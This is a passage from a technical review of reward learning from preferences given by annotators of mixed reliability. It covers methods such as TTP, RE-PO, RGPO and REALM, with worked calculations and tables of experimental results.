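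This comparison favours TTP, as Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, because RIME and MCP weren't designed for a teacher who consistently reverses their answers. When a guesser replaced the reversed teacher, all the methods learned Sweep-Into to some degree, and TTP's lead shrank. On the running task, its advantage appeared only in the second half of training. Since careless teachers are probably more common than consistently reversed ones, these smaller gains better indicate how much TTP would help in practice.

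The mixture of teachers affects how much feedback TTP needs. On a walking task, with 500 answers from two reliable teachers and three guessers, its average score was 263. Replacing one guesser with a teacher whose answers were reversed raised the score to 533, because TTP can learn from reversed answers but not from random ones. At 500 answers, scores rose in three of the four such comparisons, with an average gain of 98 points across all four. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 answers. Each score is an average of only five runs, so it is uncertain.

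The researchers also tested the separate parts of TTP on the walking task, with two reliable teachers, two guessers and one reversed teacher. The full method reached about 950. Without the confidence weights, it levelled off at about 550 because the two guessers kept adding noise to the reward.

A variant the paper labels Dawid–Skene used the same reward network but replaced the multiplier with Crowd-BT's chance of reversal. It learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and fell to roughly 700 near the end. Both formulas can represent these teachers exactly, since β values of 1, 0 and −1 correspond to q values of 1, ½ and 0, so the difference must come from how well each version trains. It doesn't show which formula describes human errors better, and Crowd-BT had a slight advantage on the passage data.

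All the teachers in these experiments were programs that answered using the same formula that TTP assumes. The identifiability theorem discussed earlier doesn't cover the experiments, because no two teachers labelled the same pair. In the tests without an agent, the true and learned rewards both used a single set of 16 feature weights, which connects the teachers much as in the regression argument given earlier. A robot's reward network is far more flexible. The experiments don't test what happens if each human teacher sees a different kind of behaviour, in which case the network might fit their answers separately and their trust values would no longer be on the same scale.

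### Letting expertise depend on the query

A single trust value can't describe a specialist. The specialist described earlier has β = 3 on half the queries and guesses on the rest. If all the gaps are 1, the best single value for her is just under 1, which gives her expert answers too little weight and her guesses too much. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

Letting a teacher's expertise vary between domains makes it harder to estimate. If the reward were known and a teacher with β = 1 answered 256 queries with a reward gap of 1, the standard error of the estimated β would be 0.14. If the same answers were split evenly among ten domains and β were estimated separately in each, each standard error would be about 0.45. A neural network can reduce the problem by sharing information between similar queries, but it needs to learn which queries are similar.

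*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) introduced an early method of this kind, Deep Crowd-BT. It learns a reward from crowdworkers' comparisons of recorded behaviour, which is then used to train an agent without further interaction with the environment. Unlike Crowd-BT, which estimates the reliability of each worker, Deep Crowd-BT estimates the reliability of each comparison. According to Hosseini and colleagues, this estimate is based on who gave the answer, what other workers said about the same query, and what the current reward model predicts.

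A simple calculation shows how these kinds of evidence can combine, though it isn't Zhang and Kashima's formula. Suppose that a worker who is right 80% of the time prefers A, while two workers who are each right 70% of the time prefer B. If their errors are independent and nothing else is known, the odds that A is better are

(0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.7/0.3)² = 0.73

so the first worker's answer has a 42% chance of being right. If the reward model has learned from *other* queries that A's reward is 1 higher, this multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72, and the chance rises to 67%. The reward model can therefore rescue a correct answer from a mistaken majority. But if it has the order wrong, it will make the correct answers look unreliable.

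Zhang and Kashima report that their model worked well on recorded Atari games and that they tested which parts contributed most. Because the recordings were fixed, a mistake in the reward couldn't change which behaviour the workers saw. The model depends on other workers' answers, which is a practical limitation because most preference datasets have one answer per query.

The closest match to Daniels-Koch and Freedman's proposal is *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (2025), by Czempin, Freedman and colleagues. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as learning a neural reward together with an expertise coefficient β_i(s), where i is the annotator and s is the situation that the agent faces:

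P(first preferred) = σ( β_i(s) · Δr )

The paper's main setting assumes that no annotator is adversarial, so β_i(s) cannot be negative. Czempin and colleagues also use a subset of trusted labels to decide which saved version of the model to keep. The paper appeared at the 2025 RSS robotics workshop *Continual Robot Learning from Humans*, which recommended four pages and had non-archival proceedings.

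These choices deal with some of the ambiguities of unrestricted β-functions. Because expertise can't be negative, the model can't fit a teacher's preference for one item by ranking the other higher and treating the teacher's preferences as reversed. If the reward model predicts trusted labels badly, low expertise is no longer a plausible explanation, so these labels provide a check on the reward itself.

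Making expertise depend on the situation, and not on the two actions compared, also helps. If a teacher compares three actions in pairs in one situation, all three comparisons share the same β, so the choices determine the relative sizes of the reward gaps. But the scale of the rewards may still differ between situations, because multiplying every reward in situation s by 4 and dividing every teacher's β there by 4 leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

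This does little harm in a contextual bandit, the setting that Czempin and colleagues studied. The agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, with no later consequences. Multiplying all the rewards in a situation by the same positive number doesn't change which action is best there. In a longer task, however, the agent may have to choose between situations. Suppose it has time for only one of two situations, the first worth 1 and the second worth 2. If the learned scale is four times too large in the first, the agent will value it at 4 and make the wrong choice. Success in a contextual bandit therefore wouldn't show that the method could train a walking robot, whose rewards add up over many situations.

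### Experts inside the network

In some methods, "expert" refers to part of the model rather than a person. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model made of several smaller networks, called a mixture of experts. For each trajectory, another part of the model sets how much each network contributes to the reward. An additional loss term encourages the model to use all the networks instead of relying mostly on one.

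If the weights for a trajectory are 0.7 and 0.3, and the two networks assign it rewards of 2 and −1, the combined reward is 1.1. The weights depend on the trajectory and not on who judged it, so two people who answer the same query get the same predicted choice probability, even if one is a specialist and the other is guessing.

PrefMoE may still help with mixed crowds, because different parts of its network can capture different patterns in the answers. Its project page reports better predictions and better agents than strong single-network methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. It may also be useful when a dataset doesn't record who gave each answer. But it doesn't estimate any teacher's expertise, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which teacher to ask.

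### How joint training can go wrong

A flexible model of expertise can explain away difficult queries that the reward model ought to learn from. Suppose one response is fluent but contains a subtle error, and another is plain but correct. The reward model has learned to like fluency and puts the wrong response ahead by 2. An expert chooses the correct response 80% of the time. With her expertise fixed at β = 1, the reward model gives her usual choice a probability of only 12%. The table shows the average loss per answer under different explanations:

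| Explanation | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong reward, β = 1 | 1.73 |
| Wrong reward, β = 0 | 0.69 |
| Wrong reward, β = −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Corrected reward, β = 1 | 0.50 |

Setting her expertise β to zero achieves 84% of the possible reduction in loss without correcting the reward. It also stops further learning from these queries, because each answer's effect on the reward is multiplied by β. If β can be negative, the wrong reward can fit her answers perfectly, but the model then treats her as choosing the worse option on the queries where her knowledge matters most.

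This calculation concerns only the loss function, and training might correct the reward before expertise falls that far. This is more likely if the reward model learns faster than the expertise model, or if the expertise model has few parameters. A minimum value for β would also help. With a minimum of 0.5, the average loss in the example could not fall below 1.11 until the reward changed. But a minimum also forces the algorithm to learn from people who really are guessing.

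Giving each teacher a single expertise number makes it harder to dismiss their answers to particular queries as mistakes, since the same number has to fit their other answers. But the method still relies on the majority being right. If most teachers share a misconception, the learned reward will probably follow them, and the algorithm will trust better teachers less for disagreeing, like the careful teacher among the length-followers in the earlier example. The outcome is worse if expertise can vary by topic and be negative, because the algorithm will then reverse the better teachers' answers on the affected topic and count them as support for the misconception.

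Mistakes can also reinforce themselves through the agent's behaviour. If the early reward model favours crouching, the agent learns to crouch, so new queries mostly compare crouching clips with each other and give teachers few chances to show that standing is better. The teachers who objected to crouching in earlier queries may also have lower trust values by then. In the Sweep-Into experiment with a reversed teacher, TTP's trust values separated early in training. Hosseini and colleagues think this corrected the reward before the agent drifted into behaviour that would have been hard to recover from.

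## Estimating annotator reliability in language-model training

The robot experiments used a handful of simulated teachers, and the algorithm knew who had given each answer. Preference data for language models comes from many more people, most pairs of texts get only one label, and published datasets often omit who gave it. MultiPref, which records who gave each label, has 227 teachers and four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, an average of about 184 labels per teacher.

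Some texts are also harder to judge than others. Most people can tell which of two replies is more polite, but checking a date may take a search, and comparing two long reports may take half an hour. Even a careful teacher can therefore judge some pairs reliably and do little better than guess on others.

### Comparisons that are hard to judge

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's reliability-aware preference learning, published in 2025, addresses this second difficulty. It began as a 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, which argues that reward models give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, largely because teachers lack the knowledge or resources to judge well. Other proposals involve asking people only easy questions, giving them an AI assistant, or relying mainly on AI feedback. Reliability-aware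 preference learning instead changes the choice model to account for how reliable each answer is.

One way to write such a change is to give each comparison its own β, set in advance from an estimate of how hard the comparison is to judge. The table shows the effect on two kinds of query, one where the responses differ in style and one where they differ in accuracy:

| Responses differ in | True gap | β | Better item chosen | Gap learned with β = 1 | Gap learned with the right β |
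| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 | 2 |

The ordinary reward model gives the difference in style two and a half times as much weight as the difference in accuracy, when it should give it half as much. Using the right β corrects this. Choices alone can't determine a β that varies by query, but this method avoids that problem by estimating difficulty separately from the choices. However, any error in the estimate distorts the learned reward. If the developer sets β to 0.1 instead of 0.2, the learned gap for accuracy is 4 instead of 2, and at 0.4 it is 1.

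The correction also assumes that teachers who can't check a fact make random errors. If a fluent falsehood misleads most of them and only 45% choose the accurate response, the ordinary model learns a gap of −0.2. Dividing by a β of 0.2 changes the gap to −1, which makes the mistake five times as large.

The workshop abstract reports that, when teachers were likely to be unreliable, the method produced preference models that gave more weight to factuality than those produced by existing methods. It gives no figures and doesn't state whether the teachers were real. The test looked at the trained model's preferences, so it is better evidence for the method as a whole than for the accuracy of its reliability estimates.

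### Training without a separate reward model

Methods that estimate the reliability of each person have mostly used a different training procedure. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It treats the language model as its own reward model, with

reward = τ · ln( probability of the response now / its probability under the reference model )

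where τ is a constant that controls how far the model moves from the reference. (Papers on DPO call it β, but it isn't a teacher's rationality.) The gap between two such rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. With τ = 0.1, a model that has made the chosen response four times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely has a gap of 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.21, so it predicts the recorded choice with a probability of 55%.

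Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add a reliability q for each teacher, the probability that the teacher's label matches the true preference. With DPO, this gives the same likelihood as Crowd-BT, except that a language model supplies the rewards. RE-PO fits it with an EM algorithm:

1. For each label, compute p, the probability that the current language model gives to the recorded choice.
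2. Compute the confidence that the label is correct, w = p·q / ( p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q) ).
3. Update the language model to reduce −w·ln p − (1 − w)·ln(1 − p), summed over the labels.
4. Set each teacher's q to the average w of that teacher's labels, and return to step 1.

In practice, RE-PO updates q after each small batch, moving it a tenth of the way towards the batch average. The same steps work with IPO, SimPO and CPO, three alternatives to DPO with different loss functions, once a formula has converted each loss into a probability.

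The table shows how strongly one label pulls on the language model when q is 0.9. The pull is the gradient on the log-odds of the recorded choice, which is w − p in RE-PO and 1 − p in DPO:

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Confidence w | Pull in RE-PO | Pull in DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

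DPO updates the model most strongly on the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, whereas RE-PO nearly ignores them. When q is above ½, w is always greater than p, so even a label with a very low w still trains the model weakly towards the answer the teacher chose. Cao and colleagues instead describe a very low w as turning the training towards the opposite answer. RE-PO reverses a teacher's labels only if q falls below ½.

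The starting value of q settles the sign ambiguity. DPO begins at the reference model, where every gap is zero and every p is 50%, so the language model provides no evidence about which annotators are right. If q also started at ½, every w would be ½, the pull would be zero, and nothing would change. RE-PO starts q at 0.9 in the main experiments, which amounts to assuming that most labels are correct.

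### Whether RE-PO recovers reliability

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating step 4 converges to a teacher's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, if the language model already predicts the true preferences perfectly and isn't undecided on every pair. They show that the log-likelihood, as a function of q, has only one peak, at the true value.

Suppose the true preference is for the better response 90% of the time on every pair, and a teacher reports that preference correctly 80% of the time. The teacher then chooses the better response on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of queries. If q starts at 0.5, the first three updates change it to 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78, and it approaches 0.8 with further updates.

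However, the estimate of q depends on the language model's confidence. If the model assigned the better response a probability of only 75% on each pair, the same 74% record would give a q of 0.98. At 99%, q would be 0.74. The teachers' estimated reliability is therefore too high when the model is underconfident and too low when it is overconfident.

Cao and colleagues tested the estimates with simulated annotators, which they created by corrupting copies of a preference dataset by different amounts. They trained a small language model on these copies and used GPT-4o's labels as a separate standard for measuring reliability. The estimated reliability closely followed the measured reliability, both for a single annotator and for a pair in which only one annotator's labels became less reliable. The experiment didn't test annotators who misjudge particular topics or share a bias.

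### What RE-PO gained

The largest experiments had no identified teachers. They used datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection based on AI feedback, and RE-PO treated each dataset as the work of one annotator with a single q. If a dataset has equal numbers of labels from a teacher with q = 0.9 and one with q = 0.6, this approach gives both a q of 0.75. It can still give less weight to a label that is unlikely under the language model, but it can't learn which teacher is more reliable.

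Cao and colleagues scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which another language model compares their responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates after a correction for length. Label smoothing, the middle column for each model, assumes a fixed share of wrong labels and estimates nothing:

| Method | Mistral-7B: standard | Smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: standard | Smoothing | RE-PO |
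| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO beat the standard method in all eight cases and beat label smoothing in six. However, the 7-point gain for DPO on Mistral is sensitive to the starting value of q. When q started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, the score was between 30.9% and 31.4%, and the gain shrank to less than 3 points.

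Some of the labels that RE-PO rejected do look wrong. One prompt asked for a single number giving the topic of a text about a film. The response labeled as preferred gave the right number but then added invented exercises about other texts, several of them wrong. The other response gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO's confidence in this label was 0.037.

On MultiPref, where each of the 227 real teachers had a separate q, RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The win rate also improved when a second language model was the judge. But RE-PO had achieved similar gains with one q for the whole dataset, so most of the benefit on MultiPref may come from discounting implausible labels rather than from telling teachers apart. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one shared q would separate the two effects.

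Most of the estimated reliabilities on MultiPref were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. Cao and colleagues take the tail as a sign that RE-PO had found the noisy annotators, and the tail persisted when they changed the starting value. An annotator with unusual tastes could also get a low estimate. Cao and colleagues checked the result using win rates and the shape of the distribution, but didn't compare the estimates with any test of the annotators' skill.

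### Weighting by agreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training the language model. Their method, RGPO, needs several labels per pair. It has six steps:

1. Convert each teacher's answer into a vote for the first response, a vote for the second or a tie.
2. Run the Dawid–Skene method with these three possible answers. This gives each teacher a confusion matrix and each pair a probability for each answer.
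3. Use the most probable answer as the label, and drop the pair if that answer is a tie.
4. Score each teacher by averaging the matrix's diagonal, which holds the chances of being right when the first response is better, when the second is better and when they are tied.
5. For each remaining pair, ignore votes for a tie, weight the other votes by the teachers' scores, and find the share P that went to the first response. The agreement is s = 1 − H, where H = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P) is the entropy of the vote. A unanimous vote gives s = 1 and an even split gives s = 0.
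6. Multiply the pair's loss by ½·(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ sets how sharply the weight rises with agreement.

With four equally reliable teachers and λ = 1, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote gets 0.59 and a 2–2 vote gets 0.50. Since s is never negative, every pair left after step 3 gets a weight of at least 0.50, however much its teachers disagree.

Reliability affects these weights only slightly. If the three teachers in the majority have scores of 0.6 and the dissenter has 0.8, the weight for a 3–1 vote falls from 0.59 to 0.55. When only one teacher votes, the weighted share is 100% regardless of that teacher's score, so the label gets a weight of 0.88 whether it comes from an expert or a guesser. The final steps therefore can't help with the usual dataset, which has one label per pair, and neither can Dawid–Skene, which needs overlapping labels.

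### What RGPO gained

Huang and colleagues trained two language models on MultiPref and on part of HelpSteer2, which has 11,824 pairs. The labels in both came from real people. But HelpSteer2 doesn't identify them, so the researchers treated the position of a label in each pair's list as a teacher. This gave six stand-ins, each of which may combine several people. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 without and with RGPO:

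| Data | Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% → 38.3% | 50.8% → 52.0% |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5% → 63.3% | 73.1% → 80.1% |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0% → 42.9% | 54.6% → 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% → 31.8% | 44.3% → 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6% → 40.3% | 31.0% → 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7% → 38.8% | 47.6% → 48.2% |

Every win rate rose, by between under 0.1 and nearly 12 points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, 10 of the 12 scores rose and two fell slightly. The largest gain was for Llama trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the model worse. Qwen scored 49.1% before this training and ended below that on HelpSteer2, even with RGPO.

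Inferring the labels accounted for most of the benefit. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama on MultiPref with DPO and only the inferred labels, the win rate reached 37.5%, compared with 38.3% for the full method. Agreement weights without the reliability estimation gave 35.8%, almost the same as ordinary DPO. The inference step also classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a simple average of the votes, so it removed many contested pairs from the training data. Removing pairs on which teachers had reported low confidence gave 36.1%. Removing as many pairs as RGPO does, but choosing them by disagreement alone, would be a useful further test of how much the teachers' scores add.

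RGPO's scores are hard to interpret. On MultiPref they averaged 0.65 and mostly fell between 0.5 and 0.8, although most of the same people scored close to 1 under RE-PO. The difference is partly due to how ties are treated. A teacher who always picks the better response but never declares a tie would have an RGPO score of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, which is lower than the score of someone who is right 70% of the time in all three cases. The lowest scores, below 0.4, belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs.

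Huang and colleagues cite the spread of the scores and the win rates as evidence for the scores, but they don't use a separate measure of skill. MultiPref includes both ordinary annotators and domain experts, so comparing the two groups' scores would be a natural test.

### One weight for every label

Without identifiers, a method can give each label its own reliability. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives comparison *i* a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, the likelihood of the label is

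½ + (wᵢ − ½)(2p − 1)

This is linear in wᵢ, so the best-fitting weight is always at one end of the range. The best weight is 1 if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 55%, but 0 if it gives 45%, so the algorithm treats a label as certainly reversed even when the model gives the other choice only a slightly higher probability. Without a constraint on the weights, the algorithm would reverse every label to which the model gave a probability below 50%. The method therefore penalises the weights, and its guarantees depend on an assumption about how good the initial fit is.

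As in joint training with a reward model, estimating a single reliability value for each teacher makes this error less likely. A weight for each label can account for a mistake by a good teacher, but when a query has been answered only once, the main evidence of a mistake is the model's own prediction.

### Calibrating a reward model to each teacher

A reward model is calibrated if the choices it predicts with 80% probability occur 80% of the time. A model trained on pooled labels can be calibrated for the group but wrong about every annotator in it. In the earlier example, an expert with β = 3 and a novice with β = 0.5 were equally likely to label any pair. The pooled prediction of 79% for a gap of 1 is the correct average, but too low for the expert (95%) and too high for the novice (62%).

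A developer could correct this after training by keeping the rewards fixed and fitting one number per teacher. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe two forms this number could take in text comparisons, both of which they use to represent a teacher's effort. It could be the probability that the teacher judges instead of guessing, as in BBQ, or a multiplier on the reward gap. In the example, the pooled model's learned gap is 1.31, so multipliers of 2.3 for the expert and 0.38 for the novice would reproduce their choices, and the ratio of these multipliers is 6, the correct value.

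The developer should fit these numbers on labels that the reward model didn't train on. A large model can memorise a careless teacher's mistakes, and the teacher will then seem to agree with the model. Each teacher also needs enough labels for a precise estimate. With 184 labels, the average per teacher in MultiPref, the estimate for a teacher with β = 1 would have a standard error of about 0.17 if every reward gap were 1 and the rewards were known. With 20 labels, the standard error would be 0.5.

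### Learning expertise from direct labels

The clearest test of estimated reliability against real people's accuracy comes from a related task. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, study supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators give the answer to each question and a language model learns to produce it. The annotators choose from a fixed list of K answers and don't compare responses. REALM gives each annotator one number q and models the probability of a label as

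q · (the language model's probability for that label) + (1 − q) / K

An annotator with q = 1 answers as the language model predicts, and one with q = 0 guesses at random. When there are two possible answers, this is the same formula BBQ uses for comparisons. REALM adjusts q and the language model together by gradient descent, without using any known answers.

For the tests with real annotators, the researchers used datasets that had trusted labels. In one, 4,048 crowdworkers marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and their agreement with the trusted labels ranged from 9% to 100%. The researchers kept only the 150 best and 150 worst crowdworkers. With one label per comment, REALM raised the smaller model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for training on labels first cleaned with Dawid–Skene.

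Across this dataset and two others with annotators of mixed quality, REALM was the best method in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. Selecting the best and worst workers makes the benefit look larger than it would be with an ordinary crowd. On a fourth dataset, whose annotators were trained and about equally good, REALM made almost no difference. Ghiasvand and colleagues also report that the learned values tracked each real worker's agreement with the trusted labels. Neither RE-PO's nor RGPO's estimates for real teachers were compared with this independent measure.

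In tests with simulated annotators, REALM correctly ranked each of three pools of three annotators on all five datasets. The rank correlation was 1.00 in one pool and 0.87 in the other two, the highest possible value there because two annotators in each pool were equally good. Pools of five and ten, which are harder to rank, gave correlations between 0.82 and 1.00.

The values were less accurate than the order. This table shows what REALM learned for annotators who gave the right answer 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, next to the values of q that its formula implies for those accuracies if the language model knows every answer:

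| Dataset | Possible answers | Learned q | Implied q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.89, 0.39, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.38, 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.82, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.21 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.25, 0 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.80, 0, 0 |

Ghiasvand and colleagues compare the learned values with the annotators' accuracies and conclude that REALM scores weak annotators too low. Much of this gap comes from how q is defined. An annotator who is right 10% of the time does worse than random guessing on all of these tasks, and q cannot go below zero. On RiddleSense and OpenBookQA, the learned values are close to those the formula gives. On PIQA, the only dataset with two possible answers, REALM also gave the *reliable* annotator a value far below the correct one.

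REALM can also learn a separate q for each annotator on each task. In a simulation with three tasks, each of three annotators was reliable on one task and right 10% of the time on the others. This version of REALM raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%. The algorithm was given a label for each question's task. The researchers suggest replacing these labels with a function of the prompt, which would resemble a β-function, but leave this to future work.

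### Why two choices are the hard case

When a question has several wrong answers, annotators' mistakes are spread among them. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 10% of the time, 37% of their combined labels are right. With four options and evenly spread errors, each wrong answer gets only 21% of the labels, so the right answer is still the most common. With two options, the single wrong answer gets 63%. Ghiasvand and colleagues call the two weak annotators near-random, but with two options these annotators choose the wrong answer 90% of the time, and they form a majority.

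This explains why, in the simulations, the largest model scored 61% on OpenBookQA but only 26% on PIQA when trained on these labels without REALM. Random guessing would score 50% on PIQA, so the model had learned to give wrong answers.

REALM scored 76% on PIQA, even though its loss is lower when the language model gives the wrong answers. In that case, REALM can fit the labels of both weak annotators, and the average total loss for three labels, one from each annotator, is 1.34. If the language model gives the right answers, REALM can fit only the good annotator's labels, and the loss rises to 1.71. Training most likely found the right solution because the language model started with some knowledge relevant to the questions. Consistent with this explanation, a smaller model's accuracy on PIQA fell from 66% to 41% when the researchers slowed the learning of q, presumably because the bad labels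 changed the model before REALM could discount them.

A single label also gives less information about an annotator's expertise when there are only two options. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time. With four options, a right answer is 3.6 times as likely from the expert as from a guesser (0.9/0.25), but with two it is only 1.8 times as likely (0.9/0.5). Allowing for the expert's errors too, telling the expert from the guesser with the same confidence takes about 2.6 times as many labels with two options as with four. If there are two options and the expert is right only 70% of the time, which is closer to the agreement rates for text comparisons, it takes about 12 times as many labels as for the 90% expert with four options.

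Pairwise preferences have two options, apart from ties. Asking for the best of four responses wouldn't necessarily make it easier to tell competent teachers from guessers, because the task is also harder. In an early OpenAI project that used best-of-four choices, labellers and authors agreed 44% of the time on the sentiment task. If we treat 44% as an accuracy and assume that errors are spread evenly, one best-of-four label distinguishes a competent teacher from a guesser about as well as a two-way choice made with 70% accuracy.

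REALM still did well with real annotators on two-choice tasks, including identifying personal attacks, so the difficulty doesn't rule out the approach for preferences. But its success on PIQA probably depended on the language model being able to recognise many of the right answers before training. Cao and colleagues warn that if the initial model is badly misaligned, RE-PO could give high confidence to wrong labels. The risk is greatest where the language model and its teachers share a weakness, such as favouring fluent answers over correct ones.

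## Deciding whom to ask and how much weight to give the answer

An algorithm can use an estimate of expertise to decide how much weight to give an answer it already has, or whom to ask next. It needs only the sign of β to reverse a misled teacher's answers. It needs the teachers' ranking on a query to send that query to the most expert one, and the ratios of their β values to weight their answers correctly. None of these uses requires the absolute scale of β, which choices alone can't determine.

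### Weighting the answers

If the choice model includes each teacher's β, the model determines how much weight each answer gets. Suppose two responses are known to differ by 1 in reward, but it is not known which is better. A teacher's answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen response by e^β. One expert with β = 3 therefore outweighs five novices with β = 0.5 who disagree with her, but not seven. If β is negative, the answer counts as evidence for the rejected response, as in TTP.

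Weighting a teacher's loss while leaving β at 1 in the choice model is a weaker correction. If a novice is the only teacher to judge a pair with a true reward gap of 1, and she picks the better item 62% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 whatever weight her answers get. The weight matters only where her answers are combined with other teachers'.

We can work out roughly how much weighting gains. Suppose each teacher gives the same number of answers on close calls, and the algorithm gives each teacher's answers a weight w. The information that the weighted answers provide about the reward gap is proportional to

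(Σwβ)² / Σw²

where the sums run over the teachers. This is largest when each weight is proportional to β. The table shows how much of that maximum two simpler rules achieve:

| β of the two teachers | Equal weights | Drop the weaker teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 0.5 | 66% | 97% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 90% | 80% |

When the teachers differ greatly in expertise, equal weights waste a third of the information, but dropping the novice works almost as well as ideal weighting. When their expertise is more similar, dropping the weaker teacher is worse than weighting both equally. This may be why Stiennon and colleagues saw no improvement when they left out the labellers with the lowest agreement rates.

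### Sending each query to a specialist

Choosing the right teacher could help more than reweighting poor answers afterwards. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with PEBBLE on two simulated tasks, cartpole balance (moving a cart to keep a pole upright) and walker walk (making a two-legged figure walk). Four simulated teachers answered the queries. Each had a Gaussian β-function, and their specialities were evenly spaced over the range of behaviour.

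The baseline sent each query to a random teacher. The alternative, max-β selection, sent it to the teacher with the highest β on that query. The researchers also compared three ways of choosing the queries, described below. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final reward over five runs, where the highest possible score is 1,000:

| Teacher selection | Query selection | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
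| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Max-β | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Max-β | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Max-β | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

With disagreement sampling, picking the most expert teacher raised the reward on the walking task by 631 points, nearly seven times the standard error of the difference, which is strong evidence. On cartpole the gain was 360 points, but the runs varied so much that this is only 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence there is suggestive.

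The algorithm had access to the true β-functions, so these gains show how much knowing the teachers' expertise could help, not how much estimating it does. Suppose one of four specialists has β = 1 on a query with a gap of 1, and the other three guess. Random selection gives the right answer 56% of the time, and perfect selection 73%. An algorithm that finds the right specialist on 60% of queries would be right 64% of the time, which is about half of the possible gain. The benefit also depends on how specialised the teachers are, and choosing between equally good generalists would gain nothing.

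Max-β selection doesn't help with inter-domain queries, such as a slow clip paired with a fast one, because even the best available teacher is nearly guessing. Disagreement sampling, which picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, doesn't filter out these queries. Similarity sampling picks the pairs whose clips are closest in the features that define the specialities, so that one specialist can judge both clips. But two very similar clips may have almost the same reward, in which case the reward model learns little from the answer.

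Hybrid sampling is meant to avoid both problems. It puts disagreement and distance on a common scale across a batch of candidate pairs, scores each pair by subtracting distance from disagreement, and picks the pairs with the highest scores. It would therefore prefer a pair with a disagreement of 0.6 and a distance of 0.1, which scores 0.5, to one with a disagreement of 0.9 and a distance of 0.8, which scores 0.1.

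On cartpole, similarity sampling gave an early boost that faded, while the boost from hybrid sampling lasted. On the walking task, both did slightly better than disagreement sampling. But at the end of training, every difference from disagreement sampling was less than 1.5 standard errors, so five runs can't establish which of the three methods is best.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes two strategies for pairing queries with annotators. Sequential selection chooses a query and then ranks the annotators for it. Joint selection considers both at once, often by multiplying the query's usefulness by the annotator's expected performance. For example, a query with a usefulness of 0.9 scores 0.09 if the best annotator's expected performance on it is 0.1. Joint selection would prefer a query with a usefulness of 0.6 and an expected performance of 0.8, which scores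 0.48. Sequential selection would choose the first query, because it doesn't consider the annotators until it has picked a query.

### When a less expert teacher is more informative

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a more expert teacher often doesn't give a more useful answer, because a teacher's mistakes can reveal how large the reward gap is. Max-β selection doesn't account for this, since it assumes that more expert teachers always give more useful answers.

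Their algorithm represents reward as a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It draws a random pair of items and asks the teacher whose answer is expected to make the distribution most accurate, then updates the distribution by Bayes' theorem. The researchers measured accuracy either by the mean squared error or by the probability the distribution assigns to the true weights.

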